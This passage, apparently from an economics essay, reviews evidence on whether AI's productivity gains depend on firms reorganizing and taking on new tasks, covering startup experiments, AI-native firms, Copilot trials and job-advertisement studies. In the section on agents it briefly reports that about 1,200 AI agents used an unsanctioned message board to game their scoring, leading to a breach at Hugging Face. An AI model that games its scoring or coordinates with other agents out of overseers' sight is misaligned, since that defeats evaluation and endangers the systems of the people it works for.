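The founders reported the results themselves in weekly surveys. Reviewers checked every AI use, but the workshop group had been told for weeks to look for such uses and may have been quicker to notice and report them. This bias is less of a problem for the results on paying customers and revenue. The figures for capital and labour are founders' expectations about how much they would raise and whom they would hire, so they don't show that the startups used less of either.

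### Most of the revenue gain went to a few startups

The revenue result is the most striking and probably the least secure. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the researchers' plan, registered when the programme began, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. The paper appeared in March 2026, before the six months had passed, so it could not show whether the workshops helped startups survive.

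An average can nearly double even if most firms gain nothing. Suppose each group has 100 startups. In the group without the workshops, 50 earn nothing, 40 earn $1,000 each and 10 earn $16,000 each, for a total of $200,000. In the workshop group, the top ten earn $34,000 each and the other 90 earn the same as in the first group. The total is $380,000, so both the total and the average are 1.9 times as high.

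The real results were less extreme, since the workshops helped more startups win customers. But Kim and colleagues found the largest gains in revenue and investment at the 90th percentile and above. The top tenth of the workshop group is only about 26 startups, so a few large contracts could change the average considerably. The researchers had planned to limit this effect by capping extreme values.

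In notes on the paper in *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides mentions a chart in which 48.1 percent of the startups without the workshops and 46.6 percent of those with them have any revenue. Only about a third had revenue at the start, so the chart probably shows the end. If so, the workshops did not raise the share of startups with revenue, and the gain came from higher revenue among those that had some.

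Startups that were further ahead at the beginning did not gain more than the rest, so it would have been hard to predict which ones would do best. Reorganization seems to have raised the chance of a large success, but many founders who tried it may have seen little change in revenue, so a founder can't count on it to nearly double revenue.

### Were the extra tasks new?

The 12 percent increase doesn't show that the startups took on new kinds of work. The researchers counted what a startup did each week to move forward, so the same activity could count again in a later week. According to thinkingaides, reviewers counted "onboarded 4 more schools" in one week and "onboarded 2 more schools" in the next as two tasks.

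Nearly all the additional tasks were internal, such as writing code, designing web pages and building financial models. The number of external tasks, such as meeting investors and finding customers, did not change. Much of the internal work was probably new to the person doing it, because AI let founders without technical training build software. Almost all of it was new to the firm, as nearly any task is at a company only months old, but none of these kinds of work was new to the economy.

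*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, uses two startups as examples, and they also mostly did familiar work in a different way. One built software that classifies requests, checks that they comply with the rules and prices bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 and four customers without hiring technical staff. The other replaced its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection with a series of AI modules. Companies were already doing all of this work, though the first startup might not have been able to without AI.

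The workshop example from Ryz Labs is closer to what the rival argument describes. Few companies would have paid to build several versions of a product and choose between them, just as Bun's developers would not have paid for a year of translation. We can't tell from the experiment's data how often this happened. According to thinkingaides, the researchers grouped AI features in a product, AI help with strategy, and products that could not exist without AI into one category of AI use. Only the last would be good evidence of new work.

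### Why startups may not speak for established firms

The median startup in the experiment had four people. A founder with three colleagues can quickly change who does what, without resistance from separate departments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long an established firm needs to reorganize, which the rival argument depends on.

It does show that founders lacked useful knowledge that took only about an hour a week to teach. *Management and Reskilling in the Age of AI* (Sadun, 2025) lists this among four obstacles: managers may not see what a technology could do, may have an interest in the old way of working, may lack people with the right skills, or may be unable to get workers and managers to cooperate. The workshops addressed the first obstacle, and a four-person startup has few of the interests or layers of staff that cause much of the rest.

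The effect on established firms could be smaller than in the experiment, because the other obstacles would remain after managers learned what to do. It could also be larger, because older firms have more inefficient procedures to replace. Some evidence suggests it would be smaller. In a study of US manufacturers, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first and gained later, and that young firms fared better than older ones.

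### Firms built around AI

New firms can start with a different organization even if established ones are slow to change. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same industry and age. Their main sample was startups that took part in Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and trains startups, between 2020 and 2024. They also studied a wider group of American startups with venture capital.

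In the Y Combinator sample, AI-native firms had 25 percent fewer employees than comparable startups. Their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower. Their hierarchies were also about half a level shorter. Investors valued them about as highly as the comparable startups, and Kim and Koning infer from this that AI-native firms create more value per employee.

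Kim and Koning describe their findings as correlational, so the comparison doesn't show that building a firm around AI makes it smaller. Before any adjustment, the average AI startup had about 13 workers and the average non-AI startup had 42, a gap of about 70 percent, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* The gap shrank to 25 percent when the researchers compared startups of the same industry and age, and unobserved differences may explain some of what remained. In the wider group of startups, the adjusted gap was 12 percent.

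One such difference is who works there. Kim and Koning, quoted in The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*, write that employees of AI-native firms are especially likely to be men, graduates of elite universities and residents of Silicon Valley. A small team of experienced engineers might have stayed small without AI. A founder who dislikes managing people may also choose to build an AI product for that reason, in which case the preference for a small team came before the choice of product.

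Another problem is that the Y Combinator startups chose their own tags. About a third called themselves AI companies, according to Buteau's *The rise of the AI native firm*, and some may have done so to attract investors. Valuations are based on what investors expect a firm to earn, and investors were enthusiastic about AI in these years. A high valuation per employee may therefore reflect that enthusiasm more than the firm itself.

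Even reliable figures on output per worker would not show whether AI-native firms are more productive, because these firms buy from AI suppliers some of the work that employees do at other firms. If a firm replaces ten people with an AI subscription that costs as much as their wages, and its output stays the same, its output per worker rises but its total factor productivity (TFP) does not.

Kim and Koning also tried to separate firms' own use of AI from their sale of it to customers. Job postings at AI-native firms mentioned coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often as postings at other startups. Mentioning these tools did not predict a smaller staff, but firms that built AI into their product had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. This fits the Toronto economists' view that adding a tool to an existing process changes little, though job postings are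 a rough guide to which tools employees use.

Gamma, whose customers type a request and get a designed presentation, is the strongest example of new work among these firms. It serves millions of users with about 30 employees. In EO's *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*, Koning estimates that the same service would once have needed tens or hundreds of thousands of graphic designers, and that the business could not have paid for them. Like the contracts Walmart never negotiated, most of these presentations would never have gone to a professional. But many users would have made plainer slides themselves, so they gained time and a better design, which are worth much less than the designers' wages.

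If small firms like these spread, employment won't necessarily fall. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a separate study that found that startups need fewer workers but founders are creating more startups, so total employment does not change. The study leaves open whether the additional startups do anything new.

### Management and AI adoption in Britain

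Established firms have to change an existing organization, and how well it is managed seems to affect whether they adopt AI at all. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, studied 1,292 British firms that answered an official management survey in 2020 and another in 2023 that asked about AI. Each firm received a management score from 0 to 1, based on practices such as tracking performance, setting targets, and training and promoting staff.

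Firms with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to be using AI in 2023. The score did not predict the use of robots, specialized software or specialized equipment, and it predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. Of the practices in the score, tracking performance and setting targets predicted AI use most strongly. In firms with several sites, AI use was about 6 percentage points lower where only headquarters could decide to introduce new products.

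The effect of management is modest. A firm whose management score was one standard deviation above average was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI, in a sample where roughly a third of firms did. The score and the firm's size, industry, age, region and productivity together explain only about 2 percent of the variation in AI use.

The study measured management three years before AI use, so AI is unlikely to have caused the better management. Coyle and colleagues are more cautious about whether good management caused the adoption. AI was new in 2023, while three quarters of firms already used cloud computing, so good managers may just be quicker to try any new technology. If so, the link between management and adoption would weaken as AI becomes common. The researchers also excluded firms that said AI did not apply to their business, half of those with usable answers. That makes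 sense for a study of adoption, but some of those firms may have seen no use for AI because they considered only their existing tasks.

Using AI may also improve how a firm is organized. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace early productivity gains to what they call organization capital, a firm's lasting knowledge of how to do its own work efficiently. Using job descriptions, they found that the gains came from employees with AI skills whose jobs built up this knowledge. If they are right, a firm doesn't have to finish reorganizing before it adopts AI, because some of the learning comes from using it.

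Both studies support the comparison between AI and computers, whose benefits also depended on how firms organized work. But the British survey recorded only whether a firm used AI in its processes, so a firm that had added a chatbot to its website could be counted the same as one that had redesigned a department.

### Less email and the same meetings

A trial at 66 large firms shows what happens when workers get AI but the organization stays the same. Microsoft had the firms give its Copilot to about half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random. Copilot adds generative AI to office workers' existing email, document and video meeting programs. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Microsoft, describe the trial in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They followed all the workers' software activity for six months.

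Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31 percent less. The average saving among everyone who received it, including people who rarely used it, was 1.3 hours a week. Regular users also seem to have finished documents somewhat faster. Time in meetings did not change, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else.

Dillon and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that workers can answer email faster on their own, but can shorten a weekly meeting only if the whole group changes how it works. This fits the view that larger gains need reorganization. The trial could not test that view, because each firm could buy at most 300 licences. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, so a team had little reason to redesign its meetings around it. Meetings may also have changed without getting shorter.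 *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, suggests that better meetings may have drawn in more work, such as brainstorming.

How much people used Copilot depended more on their employer than on anything else the researchers measured. Workers used it in 6 percent of weeks on average at one firm and 75 percent at another. The researchers could not see why, though training and management are obvious candidates.

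Dillon and colleagues found that workers did not spend significantly more time in Word or write significantly more documents, and concluded that the workers had not taken on new responsibilities. This is weak evidence, because the researchers could not see what anyone was working on and concentrated on email, meetings and Word. If an employee had used the hours saved on email to start forecasting sales in a spreadsheet, which nobody at the firm had done before, the trial would not have shown it.

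### Twenty game studios

For *Beyond Copy-and-Paste*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed managers, engineers and designers at 20 video game studios in the United States and Europe. Each studio had started by giving staff a chatbot, usually without training. Some then tried to automate whole processes that involved several teams. They got stuck because the processes relied on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that Coyle expects to matter for centralization, and someone had to write it down before the AI could use it. Some employees were reluctant to help.

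Individuals made more progress when they took on work that other teams used to do. An engineer made two-dimensional artwork, and a product manager wrote database queries. At first 70 to 80 percent of the manager's queries failed, but the failure rate fell to 5 percent after several months of additions to shared notes for the AI. These tasks were new to the workers but not to the studio, and nobody had to reorganize before starting them.

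Only three of the 20 studios had organized themselves around AI, all from their founding. They used small teams of generalists instead of separate departments for art, code and testing. One had five technical staff and another about 22 people in total. Ahmed reports that studios could produce a short playable demo in four weeks instead of four months.

About three years after ChatGPT appeared, none of the other 17 studios had got this far, which resembles the slow conversion of old factories to electric motors. But three studios are too few to show that reorganization caused the speed, and founders who set out to build a studio around AI may differ from other founders in ways that also affect speed. The time savings were also self-reported in interviews. All 20 studios had adopted AI to some extent, so the sample leaves out studios that never tried it or gave it up.

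The three studios still make games. Faster demos let them test more ideas before spending much on any of them, including some that a traditional studio might never have tested. Ahmed did not count such cases. He also warns that finding players has become harder than making games, which could limit the value of the additional ideas.

### Reorganization without a count of new tasks

Some large firms are changing how they divide work between people and software. Sadun reports that JPMorgan Chase's wealth management business started with a chat tool in 2023. In 2024 it introduced AI agents that prepared reports before advisers met their clients, and in 2025 it added software to coordinate the agents. Coordination is normally part of a manager's job. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews a study that found that 11 percent of the large American firms in the S&P 500 had integrated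 AI deeply into their business processes. The Danish study also found that large adopters moved staff out of the occupations most exposed to AI.

The evidence on reorganization gives the fourth premise fair support. The startup experiment is good evidence that firms with the same AI do better when their founders know how others have reorganized around it, at least where there is little existing organization to undo. The evidence for established firms is consistent with the premise but weaker, because nobody has randomly assigned them to reorganize.

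There is much less evidence that AI's gains will come mainly from new work. The experiment counted tasks without recording whether they were new, the British survey recorded adoption, and the Copilot trial tracked time. Gamma's presentations and Ryz Labs' parallel versions are good examples, but they are individual cases that researchers chose because they were striking. *From the firm- to the application-level* compares studies of AI in firms by what they measure, including how novel each use of AI is. For the studies of French, German and large American firms, it lists only "Adoption" under novelty. Such data would not distinguish a company that answers the same letters faster from one that negotiates contracts it used to ignore.

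## When firms will start new tasks, and how to find out

Researchers have little data on when firms reorganize and almost none on when firms start work they have never done, so forecasts of the timing rely mostly on history and on arguments about what holds firms back.

### Reasons to expect decades

When someone at the Technology Policy Institute panel in 2024 asked whether software would move from making predictions to making judgements, Bresnahan forecast that the change would take decades. He called it an organizational problem, which firms solve slowly. His forecast was about how long firms take to hand decisions to software, so it applies to new tasks only where they depend on software making decisions.

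Bresnahan's evidence was that the few companies with the most impressive AI applications were almost purely digital before AI, and those with more modest applications had already been through a digital transformation. Most other firms would have to go through one first, and he saw a "gigantic shortage" of very able people in ordinary companies.

Carol Corrado told the panel that one firm's success does not spread quickly to its rivals because each firm has to pay to collect its own data. A firm can copy a competitor's software almost for free, but the software is no use in its own production or logistics without that data. Where companies share data, she expected AI to spread very fast. Lenders already pool information about borrowers for credit scoring, for example, and Carfax attaches accident records to individual used cars. Governments can therefore help AI spread faster by requiring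 companies to share data. Many countries require banks to share customer information with competitors, and Corrado said those countries have more investment in financial technology.

Some of what a firm needs to know exists only in its employees' heads. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, cites a finding that workers hide more of their knowledge when they learn their data will train AI. He also notes that factories took half a century to displace cottage weaving.

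Trial and error adds to the delay, because a failed reorganization costs more than a failed chatbot. If the wholesaler from the earlier example lets one team set every credit limit and the team gets them wrong, the firm loses money on unpaid orders and has to restore the approvals it removed.

Ahmed's interviews with 20 game studios allow a very rough estimate of how many years firms will take to reorganize. About three years after ChatGPT appeared, none of the 17 studios that had started with a traditional organization had fully reorganized around AI. If 6 percent of such studios reorganized each year, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that none of the 17 had done so after three years, so the true rate was probably lower. Even at 6 percent a year, it would take about 11 years for half of them to reorganize. The sample was small and not random, and the rate could rise as tools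 improve or studios copy one another. Still, an estimate like this is easier to test against later data than a prediction of "decades".

### Reasons to expect a few years

If new firms take customers from old ones, the work of an industry can change without any established firm reorganizing. The three game studios built around AI, for example, already make demos much faster than traditional studios do. But new firms start small. One that begins with a thousandth of its market and doubles its sales every year takes nine years to reach half.

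AI may also help established firms reorganize. Bresnahan hoped it would ease the shortage of able people, because software companies are building generative AI into the business programs that ordinary firms already buy. Experiments also take less work, because a manager can have AI connect two departments' systems and disconnect them a week later if the idea fails.

Managers may be deciding faster as well. Michael Rosenbaum, whose company Arena Analytics sells AI for hiring, told the panel that the time from finding a potential customer to signing a contract had fallen from eight months in 2022 to 64 days since late 2023. But a firm can sign a contract without reorganizing, and Rosenbaum was describing his own company's sales.

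The best evidence of rapid change concerns agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of OpenAI's agent, Codex. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, weekly users grew more than fivefold, and the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

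Among people with business accounts who used ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period, 17.3 percent used Codex, while almost all of OpenAI's staff used Codex every week. OpenAI's staff had no usage limits and taught one another how to use it. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use would be similar wherever people had the same model. They conclude that adoption depends on things like access to files, managers' expectations and procedures for reviewing the output. This fits the third premise, that the gains depend on reorganization, but part of the gap arises because OpenAI is a software company and designed Codex for writing software.

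### Agents that can do a whole job

The most serious objection to the fourth premise, that AI is like electricity and computers, rests on a real difference between AI and earlier machines. An electric motor could turn a lathe but not replace the machinist, whereas an AI agent might replace an employee. If an agent could read the same messages as the employee, ask colleagues questions, wait for approvals and hand in the work, a firm could use it without changing anyone else's job. If the objection is right, the timing of the gains depends on when agents become good enough, and the slow pace of past reorganizations is irrelevant.

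The economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* that nearly every AI engineer and founder he talked to believed better models would soon replace most employees one for one. Smith doubted it, partly because the models of the time made things up.

Agents could remove some of the need to reorganize. The wholesaler's new credit limits took six days to pass through finance, sales and legal. If an agent did the work in each department, the three approvals might take minutes, and the firm could set limits every night without changing who decides. But the departments would still disagree, because an agent instructed to protect sales would object to the same cuts that a salesperson would.

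Serôdio thinks that even superhuman AI would not simply replace employees. Firms hire people because nobody can write a contract that covers every problem, and because an employer cannot observe a worker's effort or intentions. Replacing all employees would mean rebuilding the institutions that solve these problems, which has historically been slow. This is a better reason to expect firms to survive than to expect them to keep employing people, because a firm that runs its own AI agents can change their instructions at any time and keep a record of what they do.

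Evidence from late 2026 indicates that agents do many tasks but not yet whole jobs, even at the company that makes them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives estimates for the tasks its researchers hand to agents. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March | October |
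|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose a researcher's 39-hour week consisted of 13 three-hour tasks. At the October rate, agents would finish about six of them alone and need a person for the other seven. The real share is probably lower, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably keep those that agents are bad at. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work at OpenAI. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that people are "still central to AI development".

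A success rate that doubles in seven months could soon make all this out of date. But OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

The figures also leave out much of what makes a job hard, because a researcher has already picked the task, explained it and given the agent access to what it needs. *Harder Than the Task*, by researchers from the AI company Mercor and Copenhagen Business School, gives the example of an employee who has to work out colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is simple, but the information is spread over a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, and some information may be confidential.

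The researchers examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23 percent, claimed to cover any difficulty of this kind. Those that did usually represented authority as a written policy, and almost none included work with colleagues. So there is little evidence of how well or badly agents handle a job inside an organization. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which makes benchmarks and could profit from new ones.

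American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Radiologists remain in demand, but each product does only a narrow task, such as flagging urgent scans, so we can learn little from their case about what a more general agent could do.

OpenAI's experience suggests that firms may have to reorganize around agents anyway. *Harder Than the Task* reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to game their scoring, which led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to EconoTimes, the number of workweeks spent on safety at OpenAI rose 77 percent between January and September. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the incident. An ordinary company would not need researchers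 for such work, but it would have to decide what its agents may see and do, and who is responsible for them.

On this evidence, the objection shows that the fourth premise could fail within a few years, but not that it already has. Even if it fails, agents that fill existing jobs would not by themselves lead to new tasks, because a firm could use them to do what it did before at lower cost.

### Can anyone study tasks that do not exist yet?

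Smith also points out that it is easy to imagine a machine doing a job that people already do, but hard to imagine new tasks, because they usually need a whole new business model. If economists cannot name the tasks, it is hard to see how they could forecast when firms will start them.

Many new tasks are ones firms had already thought of and rejected. Walmart knew its small suppliers had signed terms nobody negotiated, and Bun's developers knew they could translate their program. Researchers could ask managers what work they have turned down because of its cost, then ask each year whether they have started it. This would miss tasks nobody has thought of, and forecasts will keep missing them too. But researchers could still count those tasks once they appear and find out which kinds of firm start them first.

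Anyone counting new tasks would need to define them first. Smith writes that electrification gave factory workers new tasks, such as operating new machine tools, controlling quality and planning production. But if a new task must have a new output, most of these don't count, because they were new ways to make the same goods. Someone who chose the definition afterwards could find either that electrification brought many new tasks or that it brought few.

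A more serious objection is that no result could refute the argument. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) describes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard of Danish workers whose workplaces had adopted chatbots. The workplaces reorganized tasks and created AI-related roles, but there was no effect on individual earnings or hours. A defender of the argument could reply that the workplaces had not reorganized enough, that it was too early, or that the gains went to customers and owners. Any of these could be true, but an explanation chosen after seeing the result is not a prediction. The J-curve makes it easy to explain weak productivity statistics after the fact too.

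The remedy is for proponents to say in advance which findings would count against them.

| Finding | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Five years after adopting the same AI, firms that did not reorganize have gained as much as similar firms that did | The third premise, that firms must reorganize first |
| Firms that reorganized gained more, but almost all of it came from making their existing products more cheaply | The claim that new tasks bring most of the gain |
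| Agents fill whole jobs, approvals and decisions stay as they were, and firms gain as much as those that redesigned their work | The fourth premise, that AI is like earlier technologies |
| Industries gain in proportion to their exposure scores, and data on reorganization do not improve the forecast | The conclusion that reorganization determines the size and timing of the gains |

The five-year deadline is debatable, but proponents have to choose one, because a prediction that allows AI the four decades that electricity took can't be proved wrong until the 2060s. The comparison in the first row also has to be between similar firms, because a struggling firm may reorganize out of desperation and a thriving one may see no need to.

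### What job advertisements can show

Job advertisements are the largest source of data on how firms are changing work. Wang and colleagues sampled 9.37 million of the more than 188 million that American employers posted between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each advertisement, and another labelled each task using a version of the 2023 exposure rubric. Unlike an O\*NET score, an occupation's exposure score in this study can change whenever employers rewrite their advertisements.

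The researchers grouped advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority, so that each group contained comparable jobs. Average exposure can then fall because employers advertise fewer jobs in exposed groups, or because the tasks within a group change. If $w$ is a group's share of advertisements and $E$ its average exposure in 2021, and $w'$ and $E'$ are the later values, the change in overall exposure is

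$$\sum (w'-w)E \;+\; \sum w(E'-E) \;+\; \sum (w'-w)(E'-E)$$

The first sum is the effect of a changed mix of jobs, and the second is the effect of changed tasks within comparable jobs. The third arises when both change in the same group.

Suppose employers advertise only two kinds of job in equal numbers, analysts with an exposure of 0.6 and drivers with 0.2. Average exposure is 0.4. Later, analysts make up only 40 percent of advertisements, and their exposure has fallen to 0.5 because employers have rewritten the job. The average has now fallen by 0.08, to 0.32. The change in the mix of jobs contributes −0.04, the change in analysts' tasks −0.05, and the interaction between the two +0.01.

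In the real data, average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. The table shows how much each component contributed from the third quarter of 2023 onward.

| Advertisements | Changed mix of jobs | Changed tasks within comparable jobs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
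| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

Nearly two-fifths of the adjustment therefore happened inside jobs that occupational statistics would show as unchanged. A fixed exposure score cannot capture this, so the method improves on such scores.

However, the percentages are easy to misread because Wang and colleagues added up the size of each component and ignored its direction. In the invented example, their method would assign 10 percent of the total to the combination, although it pushed exposure up while the other two components pushed it down. The actual change was also small, with average exposure falling from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after it.

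The study has worse problems as a measure of new tasks. It scores how much AI could help with a task, not whether the task is new. If an employer replaced report writing with another task that AI can speed up just as much, its score wouldn't change, even if nobody had ever done the new task. Exposure could also fall because an employer asks for more customer meetings, which the firm has always held. The researchers also compared only groups that existed in both 2021 and the later period, so they left out any kind of job that appeared after 2021.

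The study also cannot show that AI caused the change. The data do not include which employers used AI, and some employers may now write their advertisements with it, which could change the wording even if the work stayed the same. Exposed jobs are also common in industries such as finance and information, where hiring is sensitive to interest rates, so rates could explain part of the change. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis within each industry, the effect of changed tasks was similar, but the effect of the changed mix shrank. They describe the pattern as consistent with firms adjusting to AI, but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

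Job advertisements can also reveal plans that firms never carry out. *Skill Deprioritization* tracked hiring by 1,820 listed American companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. At companies more exposed to generative AI, demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3 percent and demand for skills in dividing up work fell by 23 percent, compared with less exposed companies. Demand for skills in assigning staff and resolving conflicts did not change significantly.

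Managers use these skills to organize work, so the result could mean that firms began to reorganize within a year. The researchers interpret it more cautiously, as an early signal of what firms expected AI to do. Interest rates also complicate the result. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that advertisements for highly exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT appeared, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates.

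### Surveys, new products and new firms

The obvious way to find out whether firms have reorganized is to ask them. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) argues that staff numbers can hide changes in teams and responsibilities, and that studies should follow whole workflows and record what AI agents are allowed to generate, recommend, decide or carry out. This is more useful than asking whether a firm uses AI, because it distinguishes an agent that suggests a credit limit from one that sets it.

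Surveys depend on what managers know and are willing to report. A manager may describe the process in the official plan while staff follow the old one. Researchers could check managers' answers by also asking employees, or by using the dates on documents to measure how long an approval takes. In *Position*, Yong Suk Lee adds that official surveys have falling response rates and are published late, and that private companies own most records of AI use.

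Counts of new products come closer to measuring new tasks. The EU's Community Innovation Survey asks firms whether they have introduced products that are new to their market or only new to the firm, and how much of their sales those products bring in. That distinction is close to the one between tasks new to the economy and tasks new to the firm. But a new flavour of yogurt may count as a new product without anyone doing a new task. Product counts would also miss Walmart's talks with small suppliers and the Bun rewrite, because neither gave customers a new product.

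Business registers record when firms start and often how much they sell, which could help show whether AI-native firms are taking customers from older ones. But the registers do not record which firms are AI-native, and founders have reasons to exaggerate how much they use AI. A new firm may also change an industry without adding a new task, for example if an accounting startup takes a tenth of the market by preparing the same tax returns at half the price.

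### A study that separates AI, reorganization and new tasks

Each of these measures covers one part of the argument, and an experiment could combine them. A statistical office could recruit established firms and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would get AI agents that can work in the firm's own systems, along with training. The second would get advisers who help managers redesign one process and change who decides what. The third would get both, and the fourth neither. In the experiment with 515 startups, every firm received AI tools, so the results could not show whether the workshops would have helped without the tools. That matters because Cabot Bank made most of its gain from reorganizing before the software arrived.

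Here are invented results after three years, as percentage gains in productivity over the group that got neither.

| | No advisers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 3 |
| Agents | 2 | 9 |

The agents add 2 points without reorganization and 6 points with it, so 4 points of their effect depend on reorganization. If the firms with both agents and reorganization had gained only 5 percent, the agents would have added 2 points either way, which would be evidence against the third premise.

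The study would have to be large. With $n$ firms in each group, the number needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ between the two effects of the agents is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{5.6\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of firms' productivity growth. This allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. If $\sigma$ is 20 points and $\delta$ is 4, each group needs 784 firms, or 3,136 in total. With only 515 firms, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 10 points. If many firms ignored the agents or the advisers, it would need several times more firms.

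The researchers would measure each part separately:

- For AI use, logs would show which processes involve agents, and whether the agents only recommend or also decide and act.
- For reorganization, researchers would choose a dozen decisions before the study begins, such as granting credit or changing a price. Each year they would record who makes each one, how many people must approve it and how long it takes.
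- For new tasks, they would list everything the firm delivers to customers, suppliers and its own departments. Coders who do not know which group a firm is in would compare the lists each year and mark what is new to the firm and what is new to the economy.

The next step is to estimate how much the new tasks add to output. Suppose a firm's new services add 5 percent to its output, but its existing services lose 3 percent because staff have moved to the new work. The new tasks have then added a net 2 percent. If the firm's output grew 9 percent in total, the other 7 points came from doing its existing work better. If most firms looked like this, the third premise could still be true, but the claim that new tasks bring most of the gain would be false.

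It would help to know when firms started new tasks and when they changed who decides. If most new tasks began before any such change, firms did not have to wait for reorganization. The share of firms without advisers that reorganize each year would also give a much better estimate of how long firms take to reorganize than 17 game studios can.

Because so many workers already use AI for their jobs, the study would compare more AI with less, not with none. Lee warns that AI's effects on work will keep changing as the technology improves, so results for the agents of 2027 might not hold for those of 2030. Recruiting new firms every year would show whether the gap between firms with and without advisers was closing, as it should if agents become able to fill whole jobs.

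Competition would distort the results too. If a redesigned wholesaler takes restaurant customers from one in the comparison group, part of its gain is the other firm's loss, and the study would overstate the benefit to the economy. Assigning whole cities instead of single firms would reduce the error, because most competing wholesalers would then be in the same group. It would also make the study much more expensive, since a city full of firms would count for little more than one observation if their results rose and fell together.
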